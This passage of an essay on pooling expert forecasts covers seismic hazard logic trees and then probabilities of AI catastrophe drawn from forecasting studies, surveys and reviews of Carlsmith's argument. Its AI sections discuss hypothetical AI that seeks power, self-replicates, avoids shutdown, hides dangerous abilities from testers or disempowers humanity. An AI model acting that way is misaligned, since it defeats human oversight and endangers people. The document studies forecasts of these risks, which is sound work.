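Now suppose that the same unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time. The long-run frequency of heads is then 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, not 0.54. Marzocchi and colleagues argue that a logic tree for earthquakes is like this. Its branches are alternative accounts of one site, and the branch that analysts should use is the same every year, so the mean hazard will almost never equal the true hazard.

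Supporters of the mean can accept all this and still say that 0.54 is the right price for a bet on the next toss, however the boys choose the coin. The boys' method matters only over repeated tosses. The chance of getting between 50 and 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 72% if the coin changes every time and about 1% if it never changes. The mean is therefore enough for a decision about one toss but not for predicting a long record. A decision about a building is like a decision about one toss, because a building that lasts 50 years will usually face at most one earthquake that could destroy it.

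### Average the rates or average the shaking

Engineers often choose a rate and look up the level of shaking that is exceeded at that rate. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), Bommer and Scherbaum suggest that, for this purpose, it may be more rational to average that level across the branches of the logic tree than to read it off the mean hazard curve.

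Suppose that on every branch of the three-branch tree, shaking twice as strong is ten times as rare. The shaking that the site exceeds once in 10,000 years is then 0.2*g*, 0.4*g* and 0.8*g* on the three branches. The weighted average of these values is 0.35*g* and their median is 0.4*g*, while the mean hazard curve gives 0.45*g*. The gap between the weighted average and the value from the mean hazard curve depends on the tree. In the earlier example with an active or inactive fault, both are about 0.49*g*.

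Averaging the shaking gives the top branch less influence, but it does not achieve the rate the engineers asked for. In the three-branch tree, the average yearly rate of shaking above 0.35*g* is about 0.00023, or once in 4,300 years. An expected rate of once in 10,000 years requires designing for 0.45*g*.

### Treat the branches as a sample

In a conference abstract with the same title as their paper, Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014) admit that percentiles, including the median, raise theoretical difficulties in a logic tree. A probability tree averages over everything that could happen, so its rules don't use the percentiles of its branches. The three researchers keep the percentiles by giving up those rules. They treat a logic tree as a convenient way to produce a range of models, which they regard as a sample from a wider distribution of belief about the true hazard. They call their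 method of estimating that distribution ensemble modelling, and it works just as well on separate models that never belonged to a tree.

The analyst picks one level of shaking and takes each branch's probability of exceeding it in 50 years. She then calculates the weighted mean *m* and variance *v* of these probabilities, and fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are

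*α* = *m* · (*m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1) and *β* = (1 − *m*) · (*m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1).

Repeating this for other levels of shaking gives a band around the whole hazard curve. The Beta distribution is constructed to have the same mean as the branches, so the expected loss stays the same.

Marzocchi and colleagues try this on Cosenza, which has some of the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and Bologna, where the hazard is moderate. Their tree has 15 branches, which combine five models of how often earthquakes happen with three ground-motion models. They chose the weights arbitrarily because they only wanted to demonstrate the method. In both cities the Beta distribution fits the branches' probabilities of shaking above 0.15*g* well. It also covers values beyond the highest and lowest branches, which matters in a small tree. If the truth were a sixteenth draw from the same distribution as the 15 branches,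 it would fall outside their range about 13% of the time.

The sample of models has to be unbiased, and the weights have to account for related models. Both conditions are hard to meet. Marzocchi and Montanari fit a Beta distribution to four flood models for the River Kamp in Austria, which differ only in the formula fitted to the same record from 1951 to 2021. A distribution fitted to only four points is hard to check, and any fault in the record affects all four models.

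### Two clusters of branches under one curve

Marzocchi and colleagues compared two cities using 7,200 branches of California's 2014 earthquake model. In Los Angeles, the branches' probabilities form a single hump that a Beta distribution fits very well. In Redding, in the north of the state, they are clearly bimodal, and the Beta distribution fits badly.

Marzocchi and colleagues offer two options for a site like Redding. If the analyst thinks her models represent the uncertainty well, she can fit a more flexible curve that keeps both peaks. If she thinks they cover only two extremes, she can keep the Beta distribution, which fills the gap between them. Marzocchi and colleagues accept that this choice is subjective, but consider it less so than reporting the mean alone.

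Fitting a smooth distribution to the branches can repeat the logarithmic pool's mistake of putting probability where no expert does. Suppose branches with half the weight give a 1% chance of exceedance in 50 years and the rest give 5%. The fitted Beta distribution has a single peak near 1.7% and puts 38% of its probability between 2% and 4%, where there are no branches. A reader who sees only the curve, or the band of percentiles drawn from it, won't know there were two groups of models.

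To decide whether the gap is real, the analyst can look for the choice in the tree that separates the two groups. If the choice is whether a fault is active, there may be no values in between, and a smooth curve would be wrong. If it is a number for which the tree includes only a high and a low value, such as a fault's slip rate, intermediate values are plausible. She could add a branch for them, which would let reviewers see and question her judgement. Ensemble modelling does not require this check, so a curve fitted automatically at thousands of sites will probably hide some real splits. Plotting the branches behind the curve, as Marzocchi and colleagues do for Redding, is an easy safeguard.

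### Test the mean or test the whole tree

The choice between mean and spread also affects how scientists test a hazard model against observed shaking. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, ask whether the true frequency could plausibly have come from the model's whole distribution. If it could not, the model has an ontological error, meaning the truth lies outside what the modellers allowed for. The test needs a true frequency to compare with the forecast, and there is one only if scientists specify in advance which observations count and treat them as interchangeable, such as the years at one site.

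Marzocchi and Jordan found that a test of only the mean can reject a sound model. Suppose the top branch of the three-branch tree is right, and 100 independent stations to which this tree applies record five exceedances in 50 years, exactly the number the branch predicts. The mean predicts 0.75, which would make the chance of five or more about 0.1%, so a test of the mean would reject the model. Under the whole tree the chance is about 5.6%, so the model passes at the usual 5% level. The modellers were not badly wrong, because they had included the correct rate and given it a tenth of the weight.

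*Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024), the proceedings of an Italian geophysics conference, contains the criticism that almost all consistency tests so far have used only the mean or median and therefore treat models with the same centre but very different spreads as identical.

Testing the whole tree has the opposite weakness, because a wider tree is harder to reject and modellers could avoid rejection by adding extreme branches. A pass is therefore weaker evidence for a wide tree than for a narrow one. Marzocchi and Montanari separate reliability, which is whether the observations are consistent with the forecast, from skill, which is how much probability the forecast gave to what happened compared with rival forecasts. A very wide tree can be reliable but should score badly for skill.

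There is rarely enough data for a severe test of either kind. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* describes 36 tests of two Italian models and a European one, using recordings from 143 stations between 1973 and 2019. Even if every station had run for the whole period, a map of the shaking that each site exceeds on average once in 2,475 years would imply fewer than three exceedances in total. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* reports that simulated histories scatter widely even when the map behind them is correct. When one real history disagrees with a map, it is therefore hard to tell whether the map is wrong or the difference is due to chance.

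Older records cover a longer period but are harder to interpret. Historical accounts of damage in Italy span 1,008 years, long enough that a third of sites should have had stronger shaking than a 2,500-year map shows. Hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict such historical shaking, but *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* attributes much of the discrepancy to the equations that convert between recorded motion and historical intensity, and finds no evidence of a systematic fault in the hazard models.

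### What regulators and national models use

The model behind Italy's building code, MPS04, reports the median of the branches. Its successor, MPS19, reports the mean, according to Meletti, Marzocchi and colleagues (2021), in *The new Italian Seismic Hazard Model (MPS19)*. When they wrote, officials had not yet decided whether to use the new model in the code. MPS19 also has new earthquake data and ground-motion models, so comparing the two maps would not show how much the switch to the mean matters.

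MPS19 uses ensemble modelling, so it publishes percentiles alongside the average. Its team left out the precautionary factors in MPS04 because they think hazard forecasters should describe the shaking and leave safety margins to the people who manage the risk. Marzocchi and Montanari apply the same principle to percentiles, and would give decision-makers the whole distribution so they can choose a value that suits their purpose. This seems sensible, provided the decision-makers understand that a high percentile is not always more cautious than the mean.

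They add that designers of nuclear power stations usually rely on high percentiles instead of the mean. But the mean evidently matters to the NRC too, since a paper by its staff warns that failing to capture the uncertainty in a hazard analysis may bias the mean. In the three-branch tree, leaving out the top branch cuts the mean by 63%. So even someone who uses only the mean has to capture the spread accurately first.

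According to *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, by Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, many site studies publish the mean, the median and various percentiles together, and a wider spread between these values means the study captured more uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty site studies, half of which followed SSHAC's guidelines, partly by the ratio of the mean to the median. This ratio is a quick check on whether a few high branches dominate the mean, and in the three-branch tree it is 1.5.

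The results of the 2023 US national model include maps of uncertainty. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a set of results from open-source hazard software, shows both the mean and the median, and warns that the average "can be dominated by outlier branches". It also maps the percentile at which the mean falls in each place, so readers can see where outliers dominate it.

The same page compares the alternatives at each stage of the tree. At one stage, five models estimate how the ground is deforming. The average hazard map for the Evans model differs from the overall mean map by 21% at a typical location, while the maps for the other four differ by 3% to 8%. An engineer who works where the Evans model has a large effect can find out why it differs before she relies on the mean. The difference alone doesn't make the model wrong, just as disagreeing with four colleagues didn't make Livermore's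 Expert 5 wrong.

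## Pooled probabilities of AI catastrophe

An engineer can plot the branches behind a mean hazard curve, but the models behind forecasts of AI catastrophe are rarely available, because most people state only a percentage. Analysts pool these percentages anyway, and newspapers report the results as the view of "AI experts" or "forecasters". The effect of pooling is easiest to see in a study that brought together two opposed groups and published everyone's forecast.

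### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and a version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in its 2022 tournament. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, whom the institute expected to give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It found them partly through the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

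Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that keeps the world's yearly output below $1 trillion or its population below 1 million for at least a million years.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met someone from the other group by video every two weeks. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, with a median of 0.12%. The concerned group's ranged from 2.4% to 55%, with a median of 20%.

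Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between the sceptics' median, which had started at 0.1%, and the concerned group's, which had started at 25%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the political response to AI as their reason, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to talk about regulation. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The strict definition of a catastrophe doesn't seem to explain it either. When the institute asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group.

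### Where the pooled figures fall

Rosenberg and colleagues list each participant's first and final forecasts, so anyone can calculate the pools with equal weights.

| | First forecasts | Final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of all 22 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| Median of all 22 | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Logarithmic pool of all 22 | 0.85% | 1.2% |

The linear pool was 11.9%, and nobody's final forecast was between 10% and 17.5%. The closest forecasts were 10%, 9% and 17.5%, all from concerned participants. Someone who said 10% would probably accept 12%, but the pooled figure is six times the highest sceptic's forecast and about 100 times the median sceptic's.

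The sceptics' forecasts contribute only 0.2 of the linear pool's 11.9 percentage points, so the pool is roughly the concerned group's average multiplied by that group's share of the panel. That share was one half because the institute invited eleven people from each side. With the same averages but 17 sceptics and five concerned participants, the pool would be about 6%. With five sceptics and 17 concerned participants, it would be about 18%. This illustrates Keith's objection that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right.

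The median of 2.2% is the midpoint between the two middle forecasts, which are 2% from the least sceptical sceptic and 2.4% from the least concerned member of the concerned group. Neither forecast is typical of its group.

The logarithmic pool is sensitive to the smallest forecasts, and two sceptics revised theirs to one in a million. One had started at one in 100 million and, after several changes, settled on the final figure with "frankly very little in the way of logic". The other was correcting a typing error. He had meant to enter one in a million and thought he had entered one in ten million, but the published table lists one in a billion.

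These two changes account for the whole rise in the logarithmic pool. If the two sceptics had kept their first forecasts, the pool would have fallen from 0.85% to 0.71%. The 22 participants became less worried over the eight weeks according to the linear pool, but more worried according to the logarithmic pool.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants because they disagreed, aiming for forecasts below 1% in one group and above 10% in the other. The study can therefore show what pooling does to two opposed groups, but not whether AI experts in general fall into two groups. Even in this study, someone given the 22 final forecasts without group labels would probably see one long tail. Two forecasts are below 0.01%, two are between 0.01% and 0.1%, four are from 0.1% up to 1%, five are from 1% up to 10%, and nine are 10% or more. The counts never fall from one range to the next,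 so there is no dip between two peaks, though the number of peaks depends partly on the scale. The institute's *adversarial-collab* data files record which group each person belonged to.

### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

The two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI is coming. The institute defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability that it would arrive by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. If we treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts, the chance of a catastrophe given powerful AI is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Almost all the disagreement is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

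The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The institute asked whether, by 2070, the world's output in some year would exceed the previous record by at least 15%. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was higher than the highest among the sceptics, 11.2%. Most sceptics evidently expect the economy to grow at roughly its usual pace even with AI that can outperform people at nearly everything.

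According to the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid human extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

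This looks like a structural disagreement, and the project also tested for one by asking conditional questions. The participants and the institute proposed about 250 possible cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds), and the institute collected forecasts on 37 of them, most with answers due by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

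One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' median forecast of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.25% and the concerned group's from 22.9% to 30.5%, widening the gap in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, probably because a "no" would reassure the concerned group. None of the 37 questions would narrow it much more, which suggests the groups disagree about something else.

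The groups also cared about different questions. Concerned participants expected to learn most from the growth question. Its answer would be worth about 9% as much to their median member as being told whether the catastrophe happens, compared with 0.02% for the median sceptic. The concerned group's other leading questions tended to be about whether researchers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were more often about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Answering a question that matters to one group would therefore often do little to change the other's forecasts.

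### Two models inside the concerned group

The conditional answers show that the experts in the concerned group do not all share a model, so the group is not a camp in the strict sense. Two members, to whom the institute gave the aliases Vincent and Stella, answered the growth question as follows.

| | Chance of rapid growth | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
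| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |

Vincent thinks rapid growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella noticed that the question counts only production by AI that humans control, so for her a "yes" would mean that the control problem had largely been solved. Like the doctors who both gave a 10% chance of intensive care, they would react to the same evidence in opposite ways. Five of the concerned participants thought rapid growth would raise the risk, and six thought it would lower it.

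The METR question also divided the group. Five concerned participants would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points after a "yes", but one would drop from 60% to 3%. This participant reasoned that nobody would dare to run such a test in an open setting, and that a powerful system openly displaying these abilities would probably be safe, because a hostile one would hide them. Pooling the eleven concerned forecasts and reporting "20%" as the view of one school of thought would hide this split.

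Eleven forecasts from one group are not independent opinions. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more by 2030, and the concerned group's second most informative was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most people's were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly follow their peers because they assume the peers have learned something. That is reasonable for each person, but a pool that includes both the peer's forecast and the follower's counts the same evidence twice.

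### Whether the sceptics' record earns them more weight

Superforecasters have strong records, so one could argue for giving the sceptics more than half the weight. One commenter on the institute's summary thought the concerned group's failure to persuade them was strong evidence against its argument. The commenter reasoned that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people chosen for good judgement had spent weeks on this one and stayed near one in 1,000. They added that the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake, whereas AI safety researchers may be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

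However, the institute picked the sceptics partly because their earlier forecasts were low, so it isn't surprising that they stayed low. Their track records also come mostly from geopolitical questions that closed within two years. In one large project that tested superforecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run questions. Another commenter suggested that the concerned group's position requires multi-step arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before.

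Raiffa's rule changes each group's weight in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. On the METR question, the concerned group gives a "yes" 25% and the other group gives it 1%. If the groups start with equal weights, the concerned group's weight rises to 96% after a "yes" and falls to 43% after a "no". If we treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts, the linear pool's probability of catastrophe would move from about 11.5% to 29% after a "yes" and to 9% after a "no". The pool would respond much more strongly than either group would, because most of the movement comes from the weights.

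The pooled probability probably should not respond that strongly. The rule assumes that one group's model is right about everything, so a correct forecast of METR's findings in 2030 is good evidence that the group is also right about extinction by 2100. The institute leaves open how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in a group's forecasts for 2100.

### Nearer agreement over a thousand years

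The groups' forecasts were much closer in a survey, suggested by one participant, that covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. It asked about a set of bad outcomes: extinction through AI, a fall in the human population to below half its 2023 level, or typical human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The medians were as follows.

| Chance of at least one such outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
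|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each row is a separate median. The concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome over the thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. This is a little like Manabe and Schneider's disagreement over the deep water around Antarctica, in which both expected about the same eventual warming but at different speeds.

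The groups disagreed about what would go wrong, as well as about speed. For outcomes before 2100, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance to powerful AI intentionally causing extinction, about 800 times the median sceptic's figure. The sceptics gave higher chances than the concerned group to AI leaving humanity alive but miserable, either because people used it to oppress others (4% against 2%) or because it did harm that nobody intended (2.5% against 1%). If the groups had disagreed only about a quantity such as speed, the linear pool of 35% would be a fair summary of the long run, but it combines outcomes that call for different precautions.

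The concerned group was also more hopeful, giving a 38% chance to a future this century in which powerful AI is in use, humanity has not gone extinct and typical well-being is above 8 out of 10. The sceptics gave this 13.5%, and were more likely to expect middling well-being, or powerful AI that people choose not to deploy widely. Much of the dispute is therefore over how drastically AI will change the world, for good or ill, and a pooled probability of catastrophe doesn't show that disagreement.

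### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament is a better guide to how opinions are distributed, because the institute didn't select its participants for extreme views on AI. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the tournament, reports a similar gap for extinction from all causes, with medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

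The gap between the medians is small compared with the spread within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding several answers of exactly zero. Half the superforecasters' estimates cluster near 0% on a percentage scale, and the enormous differences among them are visible only on a logarithmic scale. Apart from two very low outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly on that scale from about one in 1,000 to near certainty.

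The superforecasters' answers have a long tail towards zero, while the AI experts' answers have a broad, flat spread. Neither group shows any sign of dividing into two. The zeros also rule out a logarithmic pool of the raw answers, because a single zero makes the pooled probability zero.

The gap between experts and superforecasters grew with the time horizon. The two groups often agreed about near-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Their forecasts may have been extreme only for the distant future because their model implies trouble only then, or because people make bolder forecasts when nobody can check them soon.

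### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. When the question specified the next 100 years, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

A mean almost three times the median is typical of a long tail, in which a minority with high forecasts pulls the average up. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median therefore reaches 10% in one version and stays below it in another, although the two shares differ by only 13 percentage points.

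Rounding probably exaggerates such jumps. Someone who thinks the risk is small but real tends to write 1%, 5% or 10%, and hardly anyone writes 7%. If 45 people in a group of 100 say less than 5%, 10 say 5% and 45 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If a change of wording moves only six of them from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, so a median of 5% is only a rough measure of the group's opinion.

The survey gives some evidence that researchers don't split cleanly into two camps. About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Many researchers seem to give some probability to both extremes, like the Antarctic experts who divided their probability among several models of the ice sheet.

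Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. These are clusters of opinions about AI, so they suggest rival models but don't show that the experts' probabilities have two peaks. Despite this split, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

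Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of the surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. Some of the disagreement may therefore shrink as experts read more. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read the arguments at length and changed their forecasts very little, which suggests the effect may be small.

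### A survey of safety leaders

People who lead organisations working on catastrophic risks give much higher figures. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of prominent people in that field. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Even in this like-minded group, answers differed by a factor of at least 100. The published averages don't suggest that the distribution had two peaks.

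The median matches the eleven concerned participants' initial median in 2023. This match is weak evidence about the true risk, since people who thought the danger negligible would be unlikely to work in the field or attend the meeting. Pooling this sample with the tournament's superforecasters would again give a result that depends mainly on how many people come from each group.

The respondents also forecast different events. The 2023 collaboration counted extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. The summit and AI Impacts surveys also counted a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses control, which a forecaster could easily think more likely than extinction. Pooling across these surveys would mix disagreement about the world with differences in the event being forecast.

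### Changing the format of the question

The largest known effect of a question's format comes from the institute's survey of the general public, which accompanied the tournament. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others gave odds of one in some number, after seeing examples of very unlikely events such as being struck by lightning. Published accounts differ on whether their median was one in 15 million or one in 30 million, which are 750,000 and 1.5 million times smaller than 5%.

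The effect is evidence that such numbers are fragile, but people often overstate what it shows. The participants were members of the public estimating the risk of extinction from any cause, so the result doesn't show that AI experts' forecasts would move as much. The new format also changed both the scale and the examples, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. And the new format is not obviously more accurate. A person who has just read about lightning strikes may pick a number in the millions because the examples were in the millions, just as someone typing a percentage may pick 5 because it looks small.

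Practised forecasters' estimates can also depend on how they work through the question. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration broke the risk into separate steps and got an estimate about 100 times lower than his direct forecast. He said he had been "hedging up", partly because he disliked forecasting 0%, and he cut his forecast only from 0.2% to 0.1%. Another participant raised a forecast after thinking harder about the economic part of the definition, then lowered it on realising that an economy so small would imply the deaths of about 85% of humanity.

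A 2025 survey by the institute about the pace of AI progress had a subtler problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panel members what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

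### How the figures are quoted

Big Think reported that "AI experts said there is a 3% chance" of AI killing humanity by 2100, according to their median response. Few AI experts in the tournament can have meant exactly 3%, since their answers ranged from about one in 1,000 to near certainty. Big Think printed the superforecasters' 0.38% next to the experts' figure, which at least shows that the two groups disagreed.

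The abstract of the adversarial collaboration presents each group's median as the group's prediction, stating that the concerned participants "predicted a 20% chance" and the sceptics a 0.12% chance. Among the final forecasts, exactly one person gave 20% and exactly one gave 0.12%. The median of eleven forecasts is always one person's forecast, but nobody else in the group need have given it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* worded the AI Impacts result more carefully, reporting that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. This describes the distribution of opinions and doesn't suggest that the field had agreed on 5%. The article also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He declined after reading the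 questions because he thought many took the point of view of people who already fear an AI catastrophe, and some told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist.

The pooled figure leaves out people who, like him, refuse to answer because they reject the survey's assumptions. Only about one in seven of those invited answered. The median is too high if sceptics were more likely to decline, but it could be too low if the most worried researchers were too busy to reply. The answers alone can't show which effect was larger.

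The same study can also support very different headlines. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. An article that led with the 0.12% probability by 2100 would have been just as accurate but given most readers the opposite impression.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, has defended publishing such numbers on the grounds that policy debates need a common starting point. He would tell people what experts think and what accurate forecasters think, then ask them where they differ from either. That works only if the two figures stay separate, because someone who starts from a pooled 12% can't tell whether she is more worried than the sceptics or less worried than the concerned group.

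The gap may not matter for some decisions. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies, because both are far too high. If so, officials don't need a pooled forecast to decide whether to act. They would still need one, or some substitute, to decide how much to spend on AI risk compared with pandemics or nuclear war, and the answer could depend on whether they use 12% or 1.2%.

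## Pool multi-step arguments and arrival dates for AI

A few people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe also publish a probability for each step of their reasoning. An analyst can then see where they disagree, but must still decide whether to pool the conclusions or the steps, as with the famine experts. The best-documented example is an argument about power-seeking AI that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021.

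### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand their strategic situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or scientific research. It has six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

- Feasibility (65%): by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
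- Incentives (80%): there will be strong incentives to build them.
- Alignment difficulty (40%): it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
- High-impact failures (65%): some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage.
- Disempowerment (40%): this will grow until almost all of humanity permanently loses power.
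- Catastrophe (95%): that loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to about 10%.

### One table of reviews, several pooled answers

Carlsmith's employer asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities and published twelve of the reviews. Ten reviewers, including the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney and the forecaster Eli Lifland, agreed to be named. Nine of the twelve gave a probability for every premise.

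| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
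| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |

With equal weights, the pooled risk depends on the type of average and on whether the analyst pools the overall figures or the premises.

| | Pool the overall figures | Pool each premise, then multiply |
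|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (linear pool) | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds (logarithmic pool) | 1.4% | 4.6% |

Averaging each premise first lowers the linear pool from 13.6% to 5.6%, mainly because some reviewers consistently give high or low probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland are above average on all six premises, and their overall figures make up 95 of the 122 percentage points in the total. Ben Garfinkel is below average on five of the six. Averaging by premise counts all 9⁶, or 531,441, possible combinations of the nine reviewers' answers, only nine of which come from a single reviewer. Most of the others combine some of Kokotajlo's or Lifland's high answers with someone else's lower ones.

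The gap is also partly due to reviewers whose overall figure differs from the product of their six answers. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, for example, but he gave 65% overall. If we replace every overall figure with the product of that reviewer's answers, the average is 11.2%, still twice 5.6%.

The geometric mean of the probabilities is the same whether you pool the forecasts before or after multiplying the steps, because the order of multiplying and taking roots doesn't matter. The logarithmic pool uses odds instead, so its two answers differ. The lower one depends heavily on Thorstad, whose overall figure is one in five million. Without him, the logarithmic pool of the overall figures rises from 1.4% to 5.6%, while the linear pool rises only from 13.6% to 15.3%.

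The 13.6% is probably the most defensible of these numbers, since it averages views that people actually hold. But two reviewers' estimates account for over three quarters of it, so it is more informative about who reviewed the report than about AI.

The other three reviewers don't fit the table because they didn't estimate every premise. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, put feasibility at 85% but replaced the other premises with two of his own, each at 95%, which gives a risk of about 77%. He thought the argument should list what must go right for humanity to survive, instead of what must go wrong. The philosopher David Wallace gave 2% overall but no figure for the last premise, and an anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001% and skipped alignment difficulty. Including all three raises the average overall estimate to about 17%. An analyst who pools by premise has to leave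 out Soares, the most worried reviewer, because he rejected the breakdown.

### Superforecasters on the same premises

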